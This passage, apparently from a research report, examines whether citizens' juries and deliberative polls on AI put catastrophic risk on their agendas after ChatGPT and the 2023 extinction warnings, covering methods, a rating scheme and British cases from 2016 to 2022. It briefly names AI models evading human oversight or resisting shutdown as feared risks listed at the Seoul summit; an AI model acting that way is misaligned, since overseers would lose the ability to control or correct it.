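# Did public deliberations on AI take up catastrophic risk after ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction warnings?

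## ChatGPT, the 2023 warnings and public deliberation on AI

Public deliberation is the practice of bringing lay people together to learn about a public question, discuss it and give a considered answer. Organisers have used it since the 1970s on matters from town planning to electoral law. After the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, governments, charities, universities and AI companies held many more such exercises on artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same months, an argument broke out about how bad the worst outcome of AI could be. On 30 May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies and the two most cited computer scientists signed a statement that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Members of citizens' panels did not necessarily hear about this warning, because other people decide what a panel discusses.

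### Mini-publics, polls and consultations

Public deliberation usually takes place in a *mini-public*, a group of lay people who learn about an issue, discuss it and report. Organisers usually choose the members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The term goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed a "minipopulus" in 1989. Escobar and Elstub's *Forms of Mini-Publics* describes how organisers draw names from the electoral roll or a similar list and balance the group by age, gender, education, income and the like. This balanced selection by lot is called *sortition*. The organisers pay the participants, facilitators run the discussions, and experts give evidence and answer the participants' questions.

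Most people have little reason to study a policy question before a pollster rings, and Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* argues that conventional polls therefore record surface impressions of headlines. A mini-public gives people time and evidence before asking what they think. The deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, combines the two methods. Organisers survey a random sample, send it a balanced briefing, gather it for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to competing experts, and then repeat the survey. When South Koreans did this in August 2011 on the unification of Korea, the share who wanted their country to have nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 per cent. So lay people can deliberate about weapons of mass destruction, and the format does not exclude the gravest subjects. Fishkin's centre at Stanford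 reads such shifts as the conclusions that the whole public would reach if it were better informed. But if the briefing omits a danger, the second survey cannot show what an informed public would think of it.

Anyone may respond to an open consultation, so the respondents choose themselves and tend to come from a narrow range of social backgrounds. For example, in preparing for its 2023 AI summit, the British government and its partners arranged 24 events, which drew hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations. The UK Government's published summary, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns readers not to take the views in it for a majority or a consensus. A mini-public, by contrast, is meant to support claims about what a majority thinks or where there is consensus.

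Mini-publics come in several types, and their size and length limit how much each can cover. The figures below come from Escobar and Elstub, except the weekend length of the deliberative poll, which comes from Stanford.

| Type | Participants | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 12–25 | 2–5 days | A joint recommendation or "verdict" |
| Consensus conference | 10–25 | Preparatory weekends, then about 4 days | A joint report |
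| Planning cells | 100–500, in groups of about 25 | About 4 days | One report that combines the groups' preferences |
| Deliberative poll | 130–500 | Usually a weekend | Survey answers before and after |
| Citizens' assembly | 100–160 | Several weekends, up to a year | Proposals, usually after a vote |

Public authorities commission most of the recorded public deliberations. *Promoting Deliberative Democracy in the Basque Country in Spain*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets three conditions for these exercises: random selection, real deliberation and impact, meaning that the authority must respond formally to participants' recommendations. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* draws on nearly 300 cases. Local governments ran 52 per cent of them, regional governments 30 per cent and national governments 15 per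 cent, and 3 per cent were international. Urban planning was the most common subject, followed by health and the environment. A later OECD count reached 716 cases between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. Of the 148 cases from 2021 to 2023, 41 per cent dealt with the environment.

Deliberations on powerful AI models are unusual because the typical mini-public is a local body with a local question, whereas national governments and a few companies make the decisions about these models. The OECD's numbers also cannot measure the growth of public deliberations on AI. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *OECD Deliberative Democracy Database (2023)* records that the database includes only processes commissioned by a public authority, which excludes forums funded by AI companies or charities.

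The *sponsor* of an exercise is whoever commissions or pays for it. By Escobar and Elstub's figures, an exercise can cost from about £10,000 for a small citizens' jury to about £200,000 for a deliberative poll. The sponsor sets the *remit*, the question or task that participants formally receive. A stewarding committee of academics, practitioners and interest groups typically agrees the information packs and draws up the list of witnesses, from which participants may sometimes choose. The *agenda* consists of the question, the briefing, the speakers and the options on offer. Participants often raise topics that nobody briefed them on, but other people settle most of what they will hear before they first meet.

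### From ChatGPT to the AI summits

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect users' feedback. The limitations the company listed were everyday ones. The chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, was too wordy, and occasionally followed harmful instructions or showed bias. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, staff bet on how many users it would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president said it passed one million within five days.

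The first of the two big warnings came the following spring, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatories. It became public about a week later, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio, the Canadian machine learning pioneer who founded Mila, signed on 29 March. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that somebody shared the text on social media before the embargo ended and that pranksters added false names, which the institute then had to remove.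 It also stresses that the demand was narrow, affecting only the handful of developers able to train such models and leaving other AI research alone.

The letter raised dangers of very different sizes. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, whether they should automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. It said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Although this is a democratic argument, the letter's proposed remedies were regulators, auditors, liability rules, public money for safety research and protocols overseen by independent experts. It did not call for citizens' assemblies or give ordinary citizens any role beyond electing governments.

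The second warning was a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble, on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page, explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might make it easier and let experts see how many of their peers agreed.

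The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; professors from Chinese universities; and specialists in pandemics, climate, nuclear technology, law and philosophy. Bill Gates also signed, as did a member of the United States Congress, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang and a former United Nations high representative for disarmament. No leader of Meta, one of the largest AI developers, had signed. The range of signatories made the statement hard to dismiss as a fringe worry, but also left it open to the charge of self-interest, since some of them were selling the technology. Unlike the March letter, the statement contained no proposal, so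 a sponsor who wanted to put it before a panel would have had to supply the policy options.

Governments responded with a series of summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its declared focus was the risk from frontier AI and, to a lesser extent, the use of safe AI in public services. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, who then ran Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that participating governments concluded that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its official themes widened to safety, innovation and inclusivity, but twenty-eight international partners still agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without adequate safeguards, including helping with chemical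 and biological weapons and evading human oversight. Sixteen companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models.

France organised the AI *Action* Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, around public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was one topic under "trust". India's AI *Impact* Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, had people, planet and progress as its headings and emphasised development and wider access to AI. The official theme was therefore very different for sponsors who timed a citizens' panel to Bletchley than for those who timed one to Paris or Delhi.

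### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and present harms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but no longer is. The term doesn't imply any particular kind of danger. A frontier model can give biased advice on a job application, so a panel that spends a weekend on ChatGPT has looked at frontier AI but may have heard nothing about extinction.

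*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. This definition follows how worried scientists use the word. Signatories of a later open letter named loss of human control and malicious use as two routes to catastrophe for all humanity (Fortune, 2024). *Present harms* are harms from AI already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and lost jobs. People at the British government's events before Bletchley raised many of these, including deepfakes, online fraud, discrimination and creative workers' fears.

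AI-aided biological and chemical weapons are the clearest case of a danger on the border between present harm and catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's staff cited researchers who showed in 2022 that a model built to design medicines could design new biochemical weapons instead. The case resembles a present harm because the model was a specialised tool, far from the frontier, and the danger was human misuse rather than loss of control. But such weapons could kill on a vast scale, and the governments at Seoul listed them alongside models that escape oversight. Under the definition used here, they count as a catastrophic risk when the danger under discussion is mass death. The definition excludes cases such as a poisoner who kills one person with a chatbot's advice.

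Present harms and existential risk also had competing advocates in 2023. Connected by Data (2024), a British group that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, describes the AI Fringe, a programme of events around the Bletchley summit, as an attempt to talk about effects on society now "rather than purely existential harms". The organisations behind the warnings wanted both addressed. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for action on immediate and future risks together, and the Future of Life Institute listed bias, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms that deserved attention. A society can in principle attend to both, but a three-day citizens' jury that spends an afternoon on loss of control has less time for facial recognition or hiring software.

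### The question and three explanations

This section examines whether the public deliberations on AI that sponsors commissioned after November 2022 put frontier and catastrophic risk before participants, and if only some did, why those. A deliberation could leave the subject out, mention it in the agenda, have participants discuss it, or ask them to make a decision about it. Deliberations that left it out are also evidence. The 2023 warnings alone don't prove that deliberations changed, since sponsors may have kept asking about privacy and bias, or may have taken up catastrophic risk earlier than the headlines suggest.

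Public concern is one possible cause of a shift in the deliberations' agendas. The Center for AI Safety claimed that its statement reflected growing public sentiment and cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future. Sponsors could learn of such concern from reviews like *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It summarised the evidence on public attitudes for policymakers at the time of the Bletchley summit and urged them to involve the public in decisions. If concern drove the agendas, the agendas should shift after public opinion does, and towards what people say they fear most.

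Another possible explanation is that remits depend on the sponsor. A government hosting a safety summit, a company that wants rules for its chatbot's behaviour and a charity that works on discrimination would each write a different remit, even in the same month and for the same public. If this is right, remits should differ more between sponsors than between years.

News may also change agendas, including the release of ChatGPT, the letter and the extinction statement, and later the warnings and security incidents of 2026. If so, many sponsors' agendas should change at about the same time, soon after the event. These causes are hard to separate, because news can frighten the public and a sponsor at once, and a frightened sponsor may commission the poll that is later used to justify the panel.

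## How to judge whether an agenda has changed

Judging whether ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings changed what lay people deliberate about means comparing agendas from exercises of very different sizes and purposes. A reader can do this in four steps: decide which exercises count, read what the organisers prepared for each, rate how far catastrophic risk entered the agenda, and compare earlier exercises with later ones by the same kind of sponsor. This method gives participants' conclusions almost no weight, because research on mini-publics suggests that whoever sets the question strongly influences the answer.

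### Why the choice of question matters

People who control an agenda can often control the outcome of a discussion. Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, describes three ways this happens. Organisers may keep a problem out of the discussion. They may admit the problem but exclude some remedies, as when a city asks residents to close a budget gap through cuts and does not let them consider higher taxes. The method of deciding may also distort the result, since a consensus rule can hide real disagreement. Catastrophic risk from AI could be excluded in any of these ways. A panel might never hear of it, or might hear of it but be allowed to vote only on labelling rules. If members disagreed about it, a facilitator who needed unanimity might leave it out of the report.

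In 2020, for example, six committees of the House of Commons asked Climate Assembly UK how Britain should meet its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (2021) reports that the committees also told the organisers which topics to drop if time ran short, including freight transport and green investment. Some members later asked why nobody had covered freight, and the lead facilitators often blamed lack of time for such gaps. Members could add their own proposals in the last session, but neither of the two that called for net zero before 2050 won a majority. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) warns against reading this as informed opposition to faster action, since nobody had presented evidence for an earlier date. The same caution would apply to a vote on extinction risk by a panel that had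 spent three days on chatbots in schools.

France's climate convention of 2019–20 considered how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030 "in the spirit of social justice", a question that the government had negotiated with a citizens' group. Its members went on to propose a law against ecocide and extensive regulation of advertising. Demski and colleagues attribute part of the contrast with Britain to the wording of the question. Comparing the two cases can't isolate that effect, because the French convention also had more time, about ten times the money and members who could suggest speakers. British members stressed fairness although their question did not mention it, so a narrow question does not fully determine what members discuss.

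A sponsor can also steer answers with briefing papers that look balanced. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, analysed the briefing for Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels in 2007. The briefing set out four approaches to pensions, with arguments for and against each. But it opened with the cost of an ageing population to a shrinking workforce, both of its "facts" concerned demography, and only the last four of its 18 arguments dealt with unfairness or personal hardship. Between the poll's two surveys, opposition to a later retirement age fell from 66 to 42 per cent. Barisione does not claim that the framing caused this shift. Participants may have found the economic arguments better, and he thinks only a purpose-built experiment could separate the two explanations.

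Discussion among participants can weaken the sponsor's influence. Most framing experiments make people decide alone, but *Framing and Deliberation* reports that when participants could talk to one another, discussion cancelled the influence of the framing under certain conditions. This is a real objection to putting so much weight on agendas. It is weaker when the organisers left a subject out, because participants then have only what they already know about it. After May 2023 a participant may well have heard of the extinction statement, but the group would have had no evidence on it and no expert to question.

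Sponsors also do not necessarily choose a question because the public cares about it. In *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, Saintraint (2026) traces abortion's place on the agenda of the Irish Citizens' Assembly to a political bargain in which an independent member of parliament made it a condition for supporting a minority government. An AI agenda could change for equally local reasons, which a tally of agendas would not reveal.

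### Choosing the exercises

An exercise counts if lay people took part, received information about AI from the organisers, and discussed it with one another. The OECD also requires random selection and at least one full day. Both rules help to identify good deliberation, but a sponsor who recruits volunteers for an evening still has to decide what to tell them, and that decision is the object of study. So it is better to include such exercises and note how the organisers recruited and how long the participants met.

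Deliberative polls pass the test, but ordinary surveys fail it and belong with the evidence on public concern. Stakeholder meetings fail because people attend on behalf of a firm, a profession or a campaign, and open consultations fail when each person only sends in a response. Some online platforms are harder to classify, such as those where people vote on one another's statements without meeting. A reader should decide these cases before looking at the agendas, write down the reason, and later do the tally both with and without them.

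Each deliberation should also be dated by when its sponsor fixed the remit, since a panel that met in February 2023 may have received its question the summer before. If that date is not public, the date of the first session has to serve, and how to classify exercises from the first half of 2023 remains doubtful.

The most likely mistake at this stage is to pick well-known cases. Spada and Ryan's *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation* reviewed ten years of articles in seven journals and found 151 empirical studies of deliberation. Of these, 64 per cent presented best practices, and only seven examined cases they themselves described as failures. The paper adds that researchers have no good sense of the whole population of exercises, so nobody knows what a typical one looks like. With AI, the bias probably runs towards catastrophic risk. After May 2023 a panel on extinction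 made a better news story than a panel on parking software, so a list drawn from press coverage would overstate how common extinction panels were.

A list of public deliberations overrepresents well-known cases if nearly every entry has a famous sponsor, or if the share of agendas that include catastrophic risk falls when someone adds cases from local authorities' websites. Neutral search terms help because "artificial intelligence" with "citizens' jury" will find panels whether or not they discussed catastrophic risk, whereas "AI safety" will mostly find those that did. The searcher should use the same terms for both periods and keep a list of the cases left out. No register solves the problem. The OECD's, for example, covers only public authorities.

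### Reading four documents

Barisione proposes examining an agenda after the event by looking at who promoted and paid for the exercise, where it took place and which speakers the organisers invited. He then looks at the title, the opening statements, the facts, the policy proposals and the arguments for and against them. The narrow question of whether catastrophic risk came up can mostly be answered from the remit, the briefing, the speaker list and the options offered.

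The remit shows what the sponsor wanted to know. The OECD advises sponsors to phrase it as a neutral question in plain language, but a neutral question can still be narrow. "How should our city use AI?" favours no answer, yet it gives participants no reason to discuss extinction. The briefing shows what the organisers thought participants had to know before they could answer, and the options show what participants could choose.

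Speakers matter because participants take up what they hear. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* draws on over 380,000 words transcribed from the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, including 64 expert presentations and 24 question-and-answer sessions. Topics that experts raised tended to return in the next session, most strongly when an expert had kept to a single topic, but they did not usually displace other topics. The private table discussions were not recorded, so the public questions served as a proxy. The subject of a talk is stronger evidence than the speaker's name. A signatory of the extinction statement may have come to explain medical imaging, so the rater should look for a title, an abstract or slides.

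Participants' remarks should be recorded in a separate column from agenda items. At Climate Assembly UK, members could log issues they thought the agenda had missed on a board, and those notes count as remarks. When the organisers took up members' suggestions and held sessions on recovery from COVID-19, that topic became an agenda item. In France, members had a planned discussion of the carbon tax removed. Because an agenda can change while an exercise is running, the rater should use the final version and note who asked for the change, since a topic that participants forced onto the agenda is weak evidence about the sponsor.

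Raters can easily mistake a participant's remark for an agenda item, because final reports often mix the two. If the only trace of catastrophic risk is a sentence such as "several members worried that machines might take over", and no document from before the first session mentions the risk, the organisers did not put it on the agenda. Counting such remarks would make agendas appear to have changed after 2023, because participants by then had more headlines to repeat.

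Missing documents can also make it look as if the agenda changed. Old project websites disappear, and the slides are usually lost first. A rater who assumes that a lost briefing left out catastrophic risk will record the topic as absent from too many of the earlier exercises, and will find a change that may not have happened. Raters need a "not known" option, and the tally should show how often they use it in each period.

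### The four levels

The rating has four levels. The invented examples below all describe versions of one exercise, in which a regional government asks 40 residents how public services should use AI.

| Level | Rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | None of the four documents refers to mass death or an irreversible loss of human control through AI. | The briefing covers bias, privacy and wrong benefit decisions. |
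| Mentioned | At least one document refers to it, but the organisers set aside no time for it. | The briefing adds a sentence on scientists who fear extinction, and no session returns to it. |
| Discussed | The organisers give it a talk, a session or a discussion task, but participants make no choice about it. | Two researchers disagree over whether people could lose control of AI, and the tables talk about it for an hour. The final vote concerns public services only. |
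| Put to decision | After such a discussion, participants vote on, rank or draft an answer to a question about it. | The ballot also asks whether the state should ban models that their developers cannot reliably shut down. |

Each exercise receives the highest level that its documents support. A ballot question that participants voted on without a prior talk or discussion counts only as "mentioned", for the reason Demski and colleagues gave about the vote on earlier climate targets. The tally counts an exercise as "discussed" if it reaches that level or a higher one. The rater has to set this threshold beforehand, because anyone who tries several and reports the most striking result will usually find a change.

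The word "safety" is the most misleading. It can refer to a chatbot's bad medical advice, a self-driving car or a child's exposure to pornography, as well as to the end of human control. After 2023 it also became part of the names of summits and institutes, so later documents contain it more often regardless of their topic. A high rating is unjustified if the only evidence for it is a title. If a sentence still makes sense with "reliability" in place of "safety", it probably concerns present harms. Raters can also overlook catastrophic risk, because a briefing may describe systems that people can no longer switch off but never use the words "catastrophic" or "existential".

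One of several reasonable objections to the rating is that it leaves out what the speakers said. Extinction counts as discussed whether a single speaker dismisses it as science fiction for an hour or participants debate it openly for an hour. Barisione would call the dismissive hour one-sided, because he wants organisers to offer competing ways of seeing an issue as well as arguments for and against within one of them. The rating covers only whether the subject came before participants, so a rater who also cares about balance should record the speakers' positions separately.

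What counts as catastrophic risk is also open to dispute. Some people fear that societies will gradually hand over decisions to AI until they cannot take them back. Two careful raters could disagree about whether a briefing on dependence on automated systems describes the start of that process or merely an inconvenience.

Marking a jury on hiring software as "absent" implies no fault, since it had no reason to discuss extinction. Choosing a narrow remit is one way a sponsor keeps a subject out, so dropping all narrow remits from the tally would hide part of what one wants to measure. It is better to keep them and record how broad each remit was.

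The levels are ranked, but the steps between them need not be equal. Moving from absent to mentioned may take one sentence, and moving from mentioned to discussed a whole afternoon, so an average rating means nothing. Documents also cannot show what happened in the room. A facilitator may have skipped the session on loss of control because the day was running late. Barisione concedes that his own method has this limit and thinks that only an observer who was present could overcome it.

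Finally, raters who know a study's purpose tend to find what they hope to find. Spada and Ryan acknowledge that one of them coded all their articles knowing the purpose. It is better to have two raters work separately and to publish the number of disagreements. Hiding the dates from them would be better still, but they could still infer the approximate date of a briefing that mentions ChatGPT.

### Comparing before and after

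Comparing all the earlier exercises with all the later ones can mislead, because the mix of sponsors can change even if each kind of sponsor carries on as before. Suppose that charities have participants discuss catastrophic risk in half of their exercises and that town councils never do. If eight councils and two charities each held one panel before ChatGPT, the subject came up in one exercise out of ten. If eight councils and twelve charities each held one afterwards, it came up in six out of twenty. The share tripled, but comparing charities only with charities and councils only with councils would show no rise.

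Governments also differ in how they set up deliberations. The study *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?* found that Social Democrats in Europe are more likely to let citizens write their own recommendations, which makes it easier for an unplanned subject to reach a vote. A strict comparison would hold many such factors constant. In *From Remit to Output*, Szymaniak-Arnesen planned one for nine local climate assemblies in Poland that made 384 recommendations in total. The assemblies shared the same design, length and legal setting, so differences in their output could more plausibly be due to how broad the remit was. AI exercises are seldom so similar, and matching them more closely leaves fewer cases in each group.

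The number of exercises that take up catastrophic risk can also grow without their share growing. If catastrophic risk was on two agendas out of ten before ChatGPT and on six out of thirty afterwards, the number has tripled but the share is still one in five. Reporting the six without the thirty could mislead readers into thinking the share had grown. This mistake is easy to make here because public deliberation was already gaining momentum, which the OECD dates from about 2010, so one would expect more panels on almost every subject after 2022, with or without ChatGPT.

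The remaining difficulty is that a difference between small numbers can arise by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that organisers had participants discuss catastrophic risk in 0 of 10 earlier exercises and 4 of 15 later ones. If timing made no difference, those four exercises could have fallen anywhere among the 25. There are 12,650 ways to choose four exercises out of 25, and 1,365 ways to choose four out of the 15 later ones, so the chance that all four fall in the later group is 1,365/12,650, or about 11 per cent. Researchers usually want a chance below 5 per cent before they take a pattern seriously. Five later exercises out of 15 would still miss that mark, at 5.7 per cent, and six would meet it, at 2.8 per cent.

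The 11 per cent is the chance of seeing a split like this if timing made no difference, not the probability that timing made no difference. A high figure doesn't show that agendas stayed the same. If organisers in the earlier period had included the subject in one exercise out of ten, a random sample of ten exercises would still contain no example about 35 per cent of the time. So finding no examples in a short list is weak evidence that nobody included the subject.

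A single rating can also change the result, and that rating could depend on one lost set of slides. If a second rater decides that one of the ten earlier exercises did discuss catastrophic risk, the count becomes 1 of 10 against 4 of 15. The probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance then rises from 11 to 31 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that each exercise is a separate decision, which is often false. If one charity ran all four of the later exercises with the same briefing, the tally counts one sponsor's choice four times. Repeated speakers and identical passages are signs of such a series, which should count once. Where a sponsor ran similar exercises in both periods, comparing the two agendas may be more informative than the tally, because the sponsor is the same and the organisers may have explained why they changed the question.

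## What was on the agenda before November 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, at least five British bodies asked lay people to deliberate about AI: a scientific academy, a charity, a regulator, a research institute and the health service. None is known to have put catastrophic risk on the agenda. The evidence is good for the academy and the charity, whose organisers described the remit and case studies in detail, but weaker for the other three.

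### Remits built around existing uses

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, began a project in November 2015 on machine learning, in which computers improve at a task by finding patterns in data instead of following fixed instructions. It hired the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out what the public thought. *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) describes a survey of 978 people in early 2016, followed by two workshops in London and Birmingham, each lasting a Friday evening and a whole Saturday, and shorter evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. An online group of 244 people later did five weeks of activities. Recruiters approached the workshop participants in the street and filled quotas for age, ethnicity and social background, so the participants were not chosen by lottery.

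The Royal Society limited the project to uses of machine learning that already existed or were likely within five to ten years. The workshops covered eight areas: health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art. Participants in Birmingham compared a country where human drivers killed 1,000 people a year with one where driverless cars killed 500, but these were deaths from ordinary accidents, far from mass death in the sense used here. Ipsos MORI adds that the exercise did not cover robotics and drones, employment, or automated government decisions in any detail.

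The choice of cases narrowed the agenda much more than the ten-year time limit, which ran from 2015 to 2025 and so covered ChatGPT and both of the 2023 warnings. The case closest to a chatbot was a program that wrote poetry, and participants could not see the point of it.

In 2018 the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a charity separate from the Royal Society, held a citizens' jury on AI. The AI company DeepMind paid for it, and the RSA described the project as part of DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, published in October 2019, the jury had 25 to 29 members and met over four days. Its remit was a single question: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" Such systems make or inform decisions about people or businesses, such as whether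 to grant a loan. Experts presented cases from recruitment, health care and criminal justice.

The organisers of this jury knew that people were debating graver dangers. Before it met, Balaram, Greenham and Leonard's *Artificial Intelligence* listed five issues in the ethics of AI, the first two being AI safety and malicious use. It also cited a report on malicious AI for its call for a public dialogue on the proper uses of AI. That report came from a coalition that included OpenAI and two British centres that study extreme risks, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The RSA and its advisory group then chose automated decisions as the jury's topic, chiefly because companies and public bodies were increasingly using them.

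"Absent" fits the rules better here, though a generous rater might choose "mentioned". Balaram and colleagues defined AI safety as ensuring that autonomous systems do not inadvertently harm society. That definition covers a catastrophe, but it also covers a badly designed benefits system, and they mentioned neither mass death nor an irreversible loss of control. They were writing a report for the public before the jury met, and nothing suggests that jurors received this passage as a briefing. The jury's topic does not show that the funder steered it. DeepMind's chief executive signed the extinction statement five years later, so the company had no obvious wish to keep extinction risk quiet, at least by then. The RSA's own reason for choosing the topic, that these systems were spreading, is enough to explain the choice.

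The remaining exercises had a narrower scope. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, used citizens' juries to study how organisations should explain AI decisions. In 2019 it acknowledged that the jurors had heard a lot about the accuracy of AI systems and little about their limitations. This may have led them to trust the systems and undervalue explanations.

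The Ada Lovelace Institute convened the Citizens' Biometrics Council in 2020 to consider technologies that recognise people by their faces and other bodily features. Its members made six recommendations on bias, discrimination and accuracy, and asked for an independent body that could penalise those who broke the law. The institute called them back in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, to comment on the Information Commissioner's proposed guidance, but the council's remit predated ChatGPT.

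The fifth sponsor was the NHS AI Lab. Its public dialogue, published in 2022, was about how the NHS should decide who may use patients' data for AI. Participants wanted independent oversight and distrusted commercial firms.

| Exercise | Sponsor | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on machine learning, 2016 | Royal Society | Current uses and those expected within 5–10 years | Absent |
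| Citizens' jury on AI, 2018 | RSA, funded by DeepMind | When automated decisions are appropriate | Absent |
| Juries on explaining AI, reported 2019 | Information Commissioner's Office | How to explain AI decisions | Not known, probably absent |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council, 2020 and 2022 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Uses and rules for biometric technology | Not known, probably absent |
| Dialogue on health data, reported 2022 | NHS AI Lab | Access to patients' data for AI | Not known, probably absent |

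### Fears that participants brought with them

Some participants in these exercises worried, unprompted, about machines taking control. At the Royal Society's workshops, one Londoner feared that "anyone who speaks out against the system will be sent off by a machine". Ipsos MORI lists "relinquishing control to machines" among the broad social risks that some participants focused on. Jobs came up even more often, although the organisers had not planned to cover them. On the RSA's jury, somebody asked whether machine learning would end up "Terminator-style", after the films in which machines try to wipe out humanity.

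These remarks do not raise the ratings, but they show that the worry already existed in 2016, so a similar comment from a 2024 panel would not be evidence of change.

The RSA reports that its process seemed to ease "some of the more alarmist concerns" about automated decisions. It does not specify which concerns it meant, and the phrase may refer to something as ordinary as an unfair rejection for a job. This is not enough to conclude that organisers then saw talk of a machine takeover as a misunderstanding to be cleared up with better information.

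The way organisers teach people about an unfamiliar technology better explains the omission. Most people at the Royal Society's workshops had never heard the term "machine learning". They understood it through things they had used, such as Amazon's recommendations or a supermarket loyalty card, and had little interest in how the algorithms worked. They struggled with general questions of ethics and regulation, particularly which safeguards to demand when a machine makes important decisions without human involvement. Organisers who have seen this will choose familiar cases. In 2016 there was no familiar case of people losing control of an AI system, so sponsors could leave out catastrophic risk without deciding against it.

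This explanation is only partial, because participants in the same workshops managed to discuss care robots and a future in which every car was driverless, though many found the second a great leap. So lay people could reason about things that did not yet exist if someone described them concretely. An organiser who wanted a session on loss of control could have written a scenario for it.

### What the 2023 evidence review can show

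The closest thing to an overview of the earlier period is the Ada Lovelace Institute's review of public attitudes, published on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. It drew on 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six interview or focus-group studies, and one study in which members of the public did the research. The main findings were that people welcomed AI in science and in diagnosing disease, worried about decisions on jobs and benefits, privacy, bias and the loss of human contact, and wanted independent regulators with real powers. None of the review's seven findings concerns extinction or a loss of human control over AI.

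That silence may partly reflect the questions people were asked. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the underlying studies were not necessarily framed by questions about "safety". They mostly asked what people thought of particular uses. In a survey that the institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, respondents judged 17 technologies, and most came out as beneficial. Such a survey can't measure worry about a danger that is not on its list.

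In the review, the institute also argues that "safety", which has no agreed definition in AI, should have a broad meaning there. It points out that in medicine, air travel and food, the word covers whatever lets the public trust a product, and it wants the same for AI because AI is becoming part of the infrastructure of daily life. This argument is about how to use a word and needs no evidence about public opinion. The institute's second claim depends more on such evidence. It suggests that policymakers' attention, for example to national security, does not reflect the public's main concerns. The studies show that people care a great deal about jobs, privacy and fairness. They can't show that people care less about catastrophe, because few of them, as far as the review reveals, let people compare the two.

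The review has other weaknesses as a guide to earlier agendas. The institute calls it rapid and does not claim it is complete. Most of the evidence is British, and the bibliography lists neither the Royal Society's dialogue nor the RSA's jury, so the review missed at least two relevant exercises. At least three of the deliberations it describes were the institute's own: the Biometrics Council, the council's second meeting, and a set of juries on the use of data in pandemics. The review's scope was broad enough to include those juries, although the cause of mass death they considered was a virus and the technology they discussed was part of the response.

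The review also includes studies published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it is not a record of only the earlier period. The oldest study is from 2014, most are from 2018 or later, and some are from 2023. One of the 2023 studies, by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, asked people about foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which chatbots such as ChatGPT run. Its participants worried about jobs, bias, inaccurate answers and the coldness of talking to a machine on the telephone.

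A summary of findings is also a poor substitute for the agendas themselves. The review grouped people's views into themes, a process that would have left out a lone question about the Terminator. Its reports that people fear losing "autonomy" or "control" can mislead too, because they refer to present harms, such as losing control over personal data or over decisions like the outcome of a job application.

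The review is still a useful rough check. A well-connected institute looked for public deliberation on AI and found only nine examples. It remarked that governments had made surprisingly little use of the method for AI. The review's themes also match the remits of the five exercises. If panels had regularly discussed catastrophic risk before ChatGPT, the subject would probably have come up in a long review written for a summit on frontier AI.

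### How sure the baseline is

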